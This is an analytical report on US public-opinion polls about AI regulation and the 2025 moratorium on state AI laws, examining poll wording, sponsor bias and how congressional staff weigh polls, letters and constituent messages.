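In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used a more demanding method, the deliberative poll, in which participants study a briefing and discuss the issue with one another before giving their final views. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, housing and health care. This topic was closer to the preemption debate than anything in the Maryland survey, because the House moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws like Colorado's.

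The lab compared the participants with control groups of people who did not deliberate, 273 nationally and 67 in Colorado. This guards against mistaking a national change in public opinion for an effect of the discussion. But the groups were small, so for a result near 50%, participants and controls would have to differ by about 9 points nationally and about 18 in Colorado before chance became an unlikely explanation. The summary gives no results, so it doesn't support either side of the argument over state laws.

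### The AI Policy Institute's eight questions

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) tested the majority it had found in its own polling by asking about federal oversight in eight different ways. AIPI is a sponsor that wants mandatory safety rules, and it wrote the questions. It published all of them in *AI Toplines* (2026).

Support for oversight ranged from 59% for national-security testing of advanced models to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. Opposition never rose above 24%. AIPI asked the same 1,007 likely voters each time, so the 19-point spread comes entirely from the questions, and quoting any one result alone could mislead.

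The institute says it paired most policy options with their strongest objection, but it didn't do this in the question that produced its best result, 78%. Respondents to that question read that mandatory standards would help prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control. They read no argument for leaving AI unregulated, only that users would be responsible for anything illegal. Six of the eight questions gave a reason for each side, usually safety against red tape or slower innovation, and support on those ranged from 59% to 71%.

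The order of the questions may also have raised the 78% figure. The 59% question is the first about AI in the toplines, and the 78% question comes 15 places later. If respondents saw them in that order, they had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control several times before reaching the second. The wording also differed, so order can't explain the whole gap, but a cautious reader would still quote the lower figure. Even on that question, supporters of oversight outnumbered opponents 59% to 23%. That agrees reasonably well with the AI Policy Institute's jointly written poll on SB 1047, in which more than six in ten voters supported the bill.

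The June poll is more informative about a ban. AIPI asked about a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%. But when the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. So at least 42% of all voters (63 − 21), or two-thirds of those who had chosen the ban, no longer chose it when offered standards instead.

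The AI Policy Institute interprets the first result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a demand for prohibition, and the numbers support this. Although the numbers also suit the institute's own position, they are a serious problem for groups that want prohibition. The Future of Life Institute's poll found 64% opposed to developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but that share might shrink in the same way if respondents could choose binding safety rules. However, the two polls asked about different systems, and someone could accept rules for next year's models while rejecting superintelligence altogether.

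Half of voters said states should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% would let states regulate it without that limit, 16% would bar them from regulating it, and 14% weren't sure. AIPI adds the first two groups and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. TechNet could just as fairly add the first and third groups and report that 66% would bar state regulation now or end it once Congress passes a law.

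Both sums are correct, and they help explain the conflicting polls of 2025. The moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a federal one, so on these figures about 70% of voters had a reason to oppose it. A bill that combined preemption with real federal rules could be much more popular. How much more is uncertain, because AIPI didn't offer the option of adding state rules to federal ones. That option had been more popular than a single national standard in Demand Progress's November 2025 poll.

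The institute's findings about age warrant caution. Concern about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over, and only half of the youngest group preferred mandatory government review of new models to voluntary review. Fox found nearly the opposite in December, with voters under 30 more likely than those over 65 to want AI developed slowly. The questions and samples both differed. Fox drew its respondents from voter rolls and interviewed most of them by phone, whereas AIPI used web panels, whose younger members may be unusually comfortable with technology.

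### Whether voters care enough to act

People can want AI regulated without basing their vote on it. In September 2024, YouGov asked Americans about 40 industries, and AI was the one they most wanted to regulate, according to Public Citizen (2026). Yet when Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked 39 political issues by importance in early 2026, AI came 29th. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* also reports that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue, though from a very low starting point.

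Advocates often cite other numbers as evidence of salience. Fox found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, and AIPI found that 74% expected it to become a more important political issue. Neither question required people to weigh AI against prices, health care or immigration, as they must when they vote. Answers to questions about worry are also easy to inflate. Blue Rose found that 52% of people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned when the question specified job loss *because of AI*. Anyone worried about losing a job to AI should also be worried about losing a job at all, so mentioning AI seems to have produced some of the concern.

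Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, show more clearly how worry about AI ranks among other worries. In their January survey for the Institute for Family Studies, 38% of parents registered to vote worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects. About as many worried about the country's political direction, and far fewer (21%) worried about climate change. More parents worried about their children's health (51%), crime (50%) and the quality of education (47%).

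In an experiment within the same survey, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. They assigned the party and the position at random, then asked whether the position made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Because of the random assignment, a difference between the groups can't be due to one position having gone to friendlier respondents.

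Liability for harm to children was popular with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. It did not hurt them in the other states, and in the most Democratic states Republican voters preferred candidates who supported preemption. The brief's claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" win votes is therefore too strong. But the result in Trump's best states matters a good deal for lobbying, because senators from those states are mostly Republicans whose main electoral risk is often a primary.

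Toscano and Stone themselves advise caution about what people say would change their vote. Respondents knew only a candidate's party and one position, while real voters know much more about a candidate and may never learn the candidate's position on preemption. The detailed results also rest on fairly few people, because dividing the almost 6,200 respondents by position, candidate's party, voter's leaning and type of state leaves about 170 per group on average. The margin of error on the gap between "more likely" and "less likely" would then be roughly 10 points before weighting. Blue-state groups were probably smaller, because the institute concentrated its sample on five red states and Michigan.

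A campaigner can tell a red-state Republican senator that supporting preemption carries some risk and no obvious reward at home, but the evidence doesn't justify saying that the senator will lose the seat over it. Voters are more likely to keep paying attention to preemption when it is linked to children's safety, which may be why groups opposed to it talked about children so much.

### The dispute over Blue Rose Research's survey

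The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposes much technology regulation, attacked the Blue Rose survey in March 2026. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* accuses the firm of writing a messaging document for the Democratic Party and presenting it as research. Some of ITIF's complaints are sound, and several apply to the 2025 polls, including industry polls.

ITIF is right that one of the main questions was lopsided. Blue Rose asked whether government should prioritize helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if" that limits technology companies' profits, or helping companies innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose the first option by 58% to 20%. Both options included a drawback, but most respondents would mind job losses far more than lower company profits. The Institute for Family Studies' September 2025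 question about children had the same fault, and TechNet's main question was lopsided in the other direction.

ITIF's complaint about priming is much weaker. It says that Blue Rose told respondents the economy was "rigged for the elite" before measuring their views on AI. But the "rigged" statement was one of two answers respondents could choose. 64% chose it, and 26% chose the other, that things in America are mostly fair. Blue Rose also asked that question in December 2025 and the AI questions in separate surveys in January and March 2026. ITIF seems to have mistaken the order of the slides for the order of the questionnaire. Priming is a fair charge against TechNet's June poll and the Tech Oversight Project's data-center survey.

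ITIF is right that the slides conflate AI with the cost of living. Blue Rose claims that voters see the two as a single threat, but the slides include no survey question that tests this. Demand Progress made a similarly unsupported inference when it used general support for oversight as an argument against the SANDBOX Act.

ITIF also accuses the firm of burying the finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who thought AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both figures are on the same slide, under a heading about how Americans "aren't wholly anti-AI". On a second question on that slide, about AI's long-term impact on society, only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. ITIF doesn't mention this result, so it was also selective about which numbers to quote. The accusation applies better to the 2025 press releases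 from TechNet and Demand Progress.

ITIF dismisses the 69% as an answer about science fiction. Opinions about a technology that doesn't exist yet are less stable than opinions about grocery prices. But leading AI companies say they are trying to build this technology, and Congress has to decide whether to act before they succeed. Asking voters about it is therefore reasonable, as long as nobody treats the answers as settled.

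Its most serious point concerns the last slide, where Blue Rose reports how much different videos increased support for Democrats. The sample script includes a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, for which the slide gives no source. Campaigns routinely test whether alarming scripts win votes, but the result doesn't measure what people thought before they watched the video, and the same is true of TechNet's 76%.

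ITIF also says that readers should interpret everything else in the deck in light of this partisan purpose. A sponsor's motive is a good reason to check its questions, but it can't show that any particular answer is wrong. The same deck, for example, includes the 29th-place ranking, which a firm trying to persuade Democrats to campaign on AI had good reason to leave out.

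## Presenting polls to congressional offices, and how staff treat them

A sponsor can get a poll to a congressional office through a press release, a letter signed by allied groups, a handout left after a meeting, or a document that a member adds to a hearing record. Each of these has room for less of the poll than the one before, so a chief of staff may see only one number and not know what the pollster asked.

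### How 81% of voters became a public outcry

Common Sense Media's release on the Echelon Insights poll about the moratorium reported that 81% of voters agreed with a general statement in favor of letting states act and that 59% opposed the moratorium itself. Its *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*, which publicized a petition, rounded the first figure to "more than 4 in 5 voters" but still stated what those voters had agreed with.

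After the Senate struck the moratorium, Common Sense Media and a large coalition wrote to the four party leaders in Congress to warn against reviving it. Their letter said the moratorium failed after "widespread, bipartisan public outcry" from 45 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and "4 in 5 of Americans", among others. The last figure came with a link to the May release.

The letter no longer mentioned the statement that voters had agreed with, referred to those voters as Americans, and described their agreement with a pollster as an outcry. It also counted the petition's 60,000 signatures among the four in five. The signers had at least taken some action, but they make up about 0.02% of the population.

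Any staff member who followed the link would have found the 59%, so the coalition gave its opponents an easy way to question the rest of the letter and gained little. "Most voters opposed the moratorium, and Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%" would have been accurate and about as persuasive, particularly to the two Republican leaders among the four.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) did better with a list of ten conservative objections to the moratorium, published on 25 June, six days before the Senate vote. Under the heading "The public hates it", the list quotes the Institute for Family Studies' finding that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. "Hates" is too strong for a poll in which 27% of all voters weren't sure. But the question was about the moratorium, and Trump voters were the group a Republican senator would ask about first.

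Only one other item on the list uses a poll. In that poll, 54% of Trump voters thought technology executives were only pretending to support Trump's agenda, which is less relevant because it doesn't concern state laws. The other eight items quote people and organizations that a conservative office would recognize, including Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and an association of state securities regulators. The group seems to have treated polling as one kind of support among several, which is probably about right for an office that already has views on all of these people.

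In September, Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* linked to all the polls it cited against Ted Cruz's bill, which makes them easy to check. But its Pew figure, that 61% of Americans wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, had little to do with the bill's waivers from federal rules.

### The letters before the Senate vote

Two coalition letters went to Senate leaders on 27 and 30 June, in the last days before the vote. Neither includes a figure for public opinion. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed both, although each had already published a poll showing that voters opposed the moratorium.

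The 27 June letter did use a survey, but as evidence of harm. It reported that 15% of high school students knew a classmate who had been victimized with AI-generated sexual images. Because that figure concerns what has happened to people, a senator can't dismiss it by saying that voters didn't understand the question.

The opinion polls were most likely left out because the bill had changed. The Echelon and YouGov questions described a plain ten-year ban. By 27 June the moratorium was tied to federal broadband money, and on the night of 29 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn released a five-year version. It exempted child-safety laws, among others, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A senator shown the May poll could have replied that the new text fixed what voters disliked.

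So the groups argued about the text. The 30 June letter pointed out that state laws written to deal with AI almost always burden it, so the exemption would protect very few of them. Its example was the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices in Tennessee, the state Blackburn represents. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collected statements against the new version. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation also warned that the moratorium would cover the ELVIS Act. Common Sense Media complained that the senators had written the language without its input.

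An argument about a well-known law in the senator's own state is more specific than any national poll, and the groups could write it overnight, while a new poll would have taken days. When a bill is changing this fast, a group that has commissioned a poll is probably better off using it early to show that there is opposition, and then relying on lawyers.

Offices in both parties published these letters. Blackburn's office put the 27 June letter on her Senate website. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Tell Committee AI Presents Greater Risk to Children than Social Media* reports that the office of Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released statements and letters about the moratorium from hundreds of organizations and elected officials on 27 and 28 June. It also reports that she spoke against the moratorium on the Senate floor on the 29th. A senator can use a letter like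 this to show colleagues who else is opposed, so the signatures may matter more than the text.

### Floor speeches and hearing records

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, spoke against the moratorium on the Senate floor on 3 June, five days after Common Sense Media released its poll. The excerpt his office published in *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025) doesn't mention any polling. Markey said that the ban would put technology companies ahead of families, and that it couldn't be in a reconciliation bill because it had no effect on the budget. He promised to raise a point of order, a formal objection that a provision breaks Senate rules.

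James Steyer had also put the budget argument ahead of the poll in the Common Sense Media release. Markey had good reason to prefer the budget argument, because a point of order depends on whether a provision affects the budget, not on how many voters dislike it. A poll would have been more useful to a senator trying to persuade Republicans to vote against the provision than to one trying to get it ruled out of order.

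Poll sponsors can also reach Congress through hearings. The U.S. House of Representatives' printed record of a hearing on 21 May 2025, the day before the House passed the moratorium, lists documents that members added by unanimous consent, meaning nobody present objected. They include a letter from the Arizona Technology Council and others to Arizona's members of Congress, and one from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group. The record also contains the witnesses' prepared statements and their written answers to questions members sent afterwards.

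A poll's sponsor can get it into the congressional record by asking a friendly member to submit it, or a friendly witness to cite it in a prepared statement or written answer. This takes little effort and gives the sponsor a permanent official document to point to. But members routinely agree to include material they haven't read, so a poll's presence in the record is weak evidence that they considered it. It is stronger evidence if a member discussed the poll aloud or asked a witness about it.

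### What happens in a meeting

Few people have written publicly about meeting congressional staff to discuss AI risk. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes about 50 to 70 such meetings that Orpheus held in May and June 2023 while working on projects for the Center for AI Safety. Orpheus got the meetings by sending short, unsolicited emails to staff who handled technology policy, and was surprised by how many replied.

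Orpheus usually began by introducing the Center for AI Safety, mentioning global security risks from advanced AI, and outlining some ideas for regulation. Staff then asked about extinction, more immediate problems such as deepfakes, or how to regulate without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many also asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation, but none of these questions was about voters' opinions.

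Staff wanted to know what AI was and what Congress could do about it. A poll showing that voters want rules doesn't help much with either question, because it doesn't explain AI or say what the rules should be. According to Orpheus, staff commonly thought AI was important but had a hundred other priorities and hadn't had time to learn about it. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or taking a central part in someone else's.

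The account is limited as evidence about 2025, because Orpheus was collecting reactions to regulatory ideas with no vote approaching, and by 2025 many offices had been working on AI for two years. Orpheus also notes that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors, so a pleasant meeting is weak evidence of interest. Better evidence came from staff who shared drafts their offices were working on, or who introduced Orpheus to colleagues and, in two cases, to members of Congress. Across all these meetings, Orpheus counted about four staff members who cared a great deal about extinction risk and were in a position to help pass a bill.

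Orpheus would have brought shorter materials, a draft bill, business cards and a printed one-page summary from the start. A poll fits naturally in the summary. For the moratorium, the entry could have read: "59% of voters oppose putting a ten-year ban on state AI laws in the budget bill; Republicans oppose it 50–31. Echelon Insights for Common Sense Media, 1,022 registered voters, May 2025." These two lines give the proposal, the result for the party that matters, the sponsor and the date. A link to the full questions would let staff check the poll before repeating it to the member.

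Most of Orpheus's meetings were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below the legislative director and the chief of staff. These staffers often have to explain the issue to someone more senior, which is another reason to give them something short that they can copy.

ControlAI has published lessons from about 140 briefings on AI risk with members of the UK Parliament. These are sometimes presented as lessons about Congress, which can be misleading. MPs have much smaller staffs than members of Congress and vote with their party far more reliably, so both the person to persuade and what that person can do afterwards are different. The lessons on explaining AI risk to a busy politician may well apply to Congress too, but those on whom to approach and what to ask for need checking against American experience.

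### What senior staff think voters want

The best evidence on how staff understand public opinion comes from other issues, so applying it to AI requires inference. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of 101 senior staff, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, in 91 congressional offices. These staff draw on everything the office hears to recommend how the member should vote.

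The researchers asked staff what percentage of people in their member's district or state would agree with each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion. For four of the policies, the estimates came from a national survey of about 50,000 people. That is only about 115 people per House district, so they used a statistical model that estimates each district's opinion from the answers of similar people elsewhere. For the fifth policy, limits on carbon dioxide, they used existing estimates of the same kind.

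| Policy | Actual support, lowest to highest district or state | How staff guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on gun sales | 73–95% | 91% guessed too low |
| Limits on carbon dioxide | 50–82% | 78% guessed too low |
| Repealing the Affordable Care Act | 39–69% | Every Democrat too low, nearly every Republican too high |
| Raising the minimum wage | 57–90% | Nearly every Republican too low; Democrats also too low on average, by less |
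| Infrastructure spending | 72–86% | Nearly every Republican too low; Democrats also too low on average, by less |

Staff guesses of constituent support for policies ranged from 0% to 100%, although actual support varied much less. Within each party, staff whose constituents supported a policy more strongly mostly didn't guess higher than other staff. The exceptions were Democratic staff on the minimum wage and on repealing the health care law.

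Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* reports that Republican staff overestimated public support for the conservative position by 20 to 49 percent, depending on the policy. Democratic staff overestimated it by 5 to 11 percent, except on health care, where they overestimated support for the liberal position by 24 percent. These figures are presumably percentage points.

Errors in the district estimates can't explain misses this large. On the climate question, checks against independent local polls had found the estimates accurate to within about seven points, and 72% of staff missed by more than that. More experienced staff were no more accurate, and staff whose boss faced a close election generally weren't either. Among staff who expected their boss to win by only two points, the typical error on background checks was still about 43 points.

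Staff members' own opinions predicted their guesses much better. Staff who favored a policy gave higher estimates of their constituents' support for it than staff who opposed it, by 17 points on infrastructure and 36 on background checks. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the host says that later research by Alex Furnas also finds political elites projecting their own opinions onto the public, but gives less support to the idea that they generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

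Projection is the more useful finding here because the parties have not settled into clear positions on AI. A staff member who thinks AI rules would let China take the lead may assume that constituents agree. One who worries about chatbots and children may assume that constituents want rules. If so, the staff who could learn the most from a poll are also the least likely to believe it.

### Whether interest groups mislead staff

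Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also found that staff who relied more on business and conservative groups were less accurate than those who relied more on unions and liberal membership groups. Staff were less accurate if their member got a larger share of campaign money from the relevant industries, and more accurate if more workers in their district or state belonged to unions.

On most of the five policies the liberal position was also the popular one, so staff who listened mainly to liberal groups and assumed that the public agreed with them would have scored well, whether or not those groups knew anything about public opinion. The data therefore don't support the conclusion that technology lobbyists mislead staff about AI while safety and consumer groups inform them. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate a group's ideology from its ties to business. All five of their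 "mass-based" groups were liberal, and they counted the National Rifle Association, which has millions of members, on the other side.

Groups are harder to sort on AI. The Institute for Family Studies is conservative and opposed the moratorium, and Anthropic is a technology company that has sponsored a poll in favor of state rules. But the reason groups have this influence probably still applies. Hertel-Fernandez told Columbia Magazine that offices lack the time and money to produce good district figures regularly, and that lobbyists know this and offer staff a shortcut. A sponsored poll is one such shortcut, whether it comes from TechNet or Common Sense Media.

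### Two experiments on the staff themselves

The researchers ran two experiments within the survey to test whether groups change what staff think. The first was a list experiment about campaign money, which staff might not discuss honestly. The researchers showed half the staff four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a staff member from the other party, and asked *how many* had given them a new perspective on a policy over the past year. The other half saw the same list with a fifth item, a group that had donated to their member's campaign. Because staff gave only a number, they did not have to say whether a donor had influenced them.

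Staff who saw four items chose 2.84 on average, and staff who saw five chose 3.30. The difference, 0.454 before rounding, implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor. But its standard error is 0.27, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.98, and the true share could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

About 45% of staff also agreed that they had learned something from talking to a group that was a donor. The article describes this as staff changing their opinion after the group gave their member a contribution, but they could have learned something without the money having any effect. The experiment is weak evidence that donations buy opinions, although it fits other evidence that donors get meetings more easily. American charities can't legally give to candidates, so they have to rely more on methods such as letters and polls.

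In the second experiment, staff imagined getting letters about a bill. The researchers varied who wrote the letters, how many there were, which side they took and how similar they were. When the letters came from employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought they were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when they came from ordinary constituents and 29% when they came from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Over a third of staff who read about letters from the nonprofit's members called them "not at all representative".

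Each of these groups had only 17 to 36 staff. With 30 in each, the 28-point gap between employees and ordinary constituents would have a margin of error of about 24 points. The researchers also hadn't registered their predictions in advance, which would have prevented them from picking the most striking comparison afterwards. The groups didn't clearly differ in how likely staff were to mention the letters to their boss. The ranking is believable, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

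If it is right, it's bad news for groups like those that signed the June letters, most of which are nonprofits. It is also a good argument for polling, because staff may doubt that a nonprofit's members are typical, and a decent poll is direct evidence about people who aren't members. But the experiment didn't include a poll, so we don't know whether staff would trust one from the same nonprofit. For the industry, the result suggests that letters from a technology company's local employees might influence staff more than TechNet's 76% figure.

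### How much attention polls get

More than 80% of the senior staff in the 2016 survey said that constituents' opinions or communications were extremely or very important to their advice. Opinion in the member's district or state was important to 76% of Democratic staff and 86% of Republican staff, while only 20% and 33% said the same about national opinion. Nearly all of the 2025 AI polls measured national opinion.

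Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues assume rather than find that staff gauge opinion partly through interest groups' polls. In 2017 they conducted follow-up interviews with 18 senior staff, 11 from Democratic offices and seven from Republican ones, and found that polls played a small part. A few offices ran polls occasionally, but rarely on a specific policy and not often enough to keep up with opinion. One chief of staff wanted to survey a representative sample of constituents but said the office couldn't afford it.

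Offices relied instead on the calls, letters and emails they received and on groups they already knew. When nobody had contacted an office about a bill, its staff often phoned people the bill would affect to ask what they thought. One chief of staff described an office that did this whenever the member wanted to introduce legislation. Several staffers used some form of the word "trust" to explain whom they called.

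An office that phones a group it trusts will hear about the group's poll from someone whose judgment it already values, while the same numbers from a group it has never heard of may have no effect. Orpheus similarly thought that most of the value of the 2023 trip came from finding a few sympathetic staff members and getting to know them.

At least a quarter of Republican staff in the 2016 survey called the US Chamber of Commerce's positions, resources and information "very important" to them, and at least a quarter said the same of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In 2025 the Chamber backed the moratorium and Heritage criticized it. A Republican office that consulted groups it respected, as usual, would have heard both sides, and a poll of Republican voters might then have counted for more than usual. This is speculation, since staff may well have rated these groups differently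 by 2025.

Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common any of these habits are. They also took place in a year when Congress was busy with health care, an issue on which offices heard from a great many people. Offices may have fewer calls to count on an obscure bill. An office with no other information has more reason to look at a poll, though it also has less reason to care about the results.

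### Giving legislators their constituents' opinions

Two sets of field experiments tested what happens when legislators get reliable information about their constituents, and they came out very differently.

In 2008, researchers surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special summer session of the state legislature. They gave half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because they were chosen at random, the difference is good evidence that the information changed votes.

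The surveys didn't need to be very precise to have this effect. New Mexico's lower house has 70 districts, so the surveys averaged about 150 respondents per district. Even with a simple random sample of that size, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about eight points.

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, had much less success. They invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look at an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large national survey. Congress has only 535 members, so most or all of these legislators were state legislators. Despite much effort to reach them, only 11% opened the dashboard in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. So few opened it that a small improvement would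 have been hard to detect, but there was clearly no large one.

Kalla and Porter suggest that elected officials may resist factual information. The New Mexico result makes that hard to accept as a general rule, and at least part of the difference has simpler explanations. In New Mexico, the researchers sent each legislator survey results on proposals that the legislature was about to consider in a short session. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to visit a website, which gave a general picture of opinion. The experiments also measured different things, and a legislator could vote differently on one spending bill because of a survey and still be a poor judge of opinion on guns or health care.

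If timing and relevance explain the difference, the 2025 moratorium polls had one advantage of the New Mexico surveys. They covered a provision that senators were about to decide on, and most senators probably had little idea what voters thought of it. Unlike the New Mexico surveys, though, the polls lacked local results.

The Tech Oversight Project's 2026 polls in Jay Obernolte's and Lori Trahan's districts came closer. They had more respondents per district than the New Mexico surveys and asked about policies that each member was working on. But the group published the results under headlines accusing both members of defying their constituents, whereas the New Mexico legislators got their results from researchers who weren't campaigning against them. A member under attack has an obvious reason to dismiss the poll, as do the member's staff. A sponsor that wants to persuade a member rather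 than embarrass them could take the local results to the office before the vote and hold the press release until the member has had a chance to respond.

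## Adding calls, emails and petitions

A poll records the opinions of everyone who answers, including people who had never thought about the subject and will soon forget it. Constituent contact, meaning calls, emails, letters, visits and petition signatures from the people a member of Congress represents, shows that some of them cared enough to act. Campaigns on AI needed that kind of evidence more than another poll showing majority support, because an office could easily believe that most voters wanted AI rules and still doubt that any of them would remember how the member voted.

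Staff treat contact from constituents as a sign of who will vote, donate or volunteer at the next election. In 2017 a chief of staff told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues that people who attend public meetings pass political information on to their neighbors, so "maybe they're more important than the other 719,000 people" in the district. Staff don't assume these people are typical, as their doubts about constituents' letters in the 2016 survey showed.

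In a survey of 1,001 adults that Neblo's team at Ohio State University ran between August and October 2025, 22% said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year (Neblo 2025, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*). People tend to overreport such contact, so Neblo estimates the true share at about one in seven, with college graduates more likely to have made contact. An office that considers only the messages it receives therefore misses about six in seven adults, whom a decent poll includes.

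### What an office does with a message

Nearly every congressional office records the calls, emails and letters it receives in a database. Many offices use the sender's address to screen out people who live outside the district or state. Staff then separate requests for help, such as with a late veterans' benefit, from opinions about legislation.

Junior staff and interns usually handle messages that express an opinion. They tag each one by subject and side, group it with similar messages and send a stock reply. If there is no stock reply, someone has to write one, and the legislative director or chief of staff almost always has to approve it. The first few messages about an unfamiliar bill may therefore get more attention from senior staff than the next few hundred. The moratorium was unfamiliar in May 2025, which was a good reason to write early.

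Most offices then summarize the messages in a mail report. In 2013 and 2014, the political scientist Claire Abernathy asked staff in 107 House offices about these reports as part of a survey described in LegBranch's *Managing constituent correspondence*. About two-thirds of offices produced a report every week, and 8% never produced one. The chief of staff received the report in 78% of offices, and the member in only half.

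In 49% of offices, the reports listed only the "top" issues of the period, most often the top three or five. Only 11% gave the numbers for and against on each issue, and only 25% quoted constituents. So in a week dominated by health care, a few dozen messages about AI would often not have reached anyone senior unless a junior staffer found one striking enough to pass on. Before a vote, though, staff commonly search the database for everything on that bill, and even a few messages can show up then.

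These figures are more than ten years old, but each House office still analyzes trends in its own mail by hand, according to *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Ward, 2025). Ward directs the House's own technology team and earlier founded one of the companies that supply these databases.

Advocacy groups write form emails, which supporters send with a click. These emails reach House offices through a separate channel called Communicating with Congress, which delivers each message to the right office but also makes mass mailings easy to recognize and set aside. Staff estimate that form emails make up at least two-thirds of what they receive. One chief of staff remembered answering a constituent who replied that they had never written, apparently having forgotten signing a form email.

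Visits mostly bypass this system. A constituent who gets an appointment usually has 15 to 30 minutes with someone who works on policy. District staff also note what people ask at town halls and civic meetings. Social media posts get the least attention, because offices rarely enter them in the database.

Congressional offices count messages instead of studying them because they have too few staff to do both. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, cites a British government estimate that 25 analysts needed three months to process 30,000 responses to a public consultation. At that pace, an office receiving 150,000 messages a year would need about 31 analysts, but a House member can employ only 18 full-time staff in total. Consultation responses are longer than most emails to Congress, but even if each email took a quarter of the time, processing them would occupy nearly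 half the staff.

### What the AI campaigns sent

On 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate voted on the moratorium, Common Sense Media announced that more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking senators to remove it. Consumer Reports, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen helped coordinate the campaign. If the signers were spread evenly across the states, each senator had about 1,200 of them as constituents.

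The announcement gives no state totals and doesn't explain how the signatures would reach individual offices. A senator from Iowa needs to know how many Iowans signed. A national total is as easy to dismiss as a national poll and, unlike a poll, represents only the people who took part.

During the fight over the defense bill in November, Demand Progress led a coalition of more than 250 groups against adding preemption to the bill. It also ran a campaign that it says "drove more than 61,000 petition actions to Congress". "Petition actions" could mean people or messages, and one person in a state can send three messages by writing to their representative and both senators.

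The largest total comes from ControlAI (2026), which reports that between December 2024 and January 2026 more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send lawmakers over 160,000 messages about the extinction risk from superintelligence. This total can't be used as a figure for Congress because it combines the United States and the United Kingdom, and ControlAI doesn't give the American share.

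The total works out to about 5.3 messages per person. An American who wrote once to each of their own members of Congress would send three, and a Briton who wrote once to their own MP would send one. Even if every user were American, the average user must have written to the same lawmaker more than once or written to lawmakers who didn't represent them. Repeat messages are a reasonable sign of commitment, but an office that recognizes the name will know they came from the same person.

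### How large these numbers are

Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year. That is about 151,000 for each of the 535 offices, or 2,900 a week. Demand Progress's 61,000 actions average 114 per office, less than 0.1% of what an office receives in a year.

The campaign was about a plan that lasted about two weeks, so its messages should be compared with two weeks of communications rather than a year's. An average office would have received around 5,800 communications in that time, and the campaign's average of 114 per office is 2% of that. If each action was one person's message to three offices, the average triples to 342, or 6%.

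The average also hides a large difference between the House and the Senate, because the country's letter writers are divided among 435 House members but only 50 pairs of senators.

| What 61,000 "actions" could mean | Total messages | Average, all offices | Average House office | Average Senate office | Share of two weeks' mail, all offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,300 people, each writing to three offices | 61,000 | 114 | 47 | 407 | 2% |
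| 61,000 people, each writing to three offices | 183,000 | 342 | 140 | 1,220 | 6% |

State size matters even more. If senders were distributed across states in proportion to population, a California senator would have received about 7,000 messages on the higher reading, and a Wyoming senator about 100.

The 81 million figure is a rough guide. Noveck's written testimony attaches a note to it, but the note is about New Jersey's call centers and gives no source. In the hearing transcript, the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Noveck describes all 81 million as "calls", but the written testimony includes emails and tour requests in that total, so they can't both be right. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, counted more than 200 million communications in 2004. If that is closer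 to today's total, the AI campaigns made up an even smaller share of the communications Congress received.

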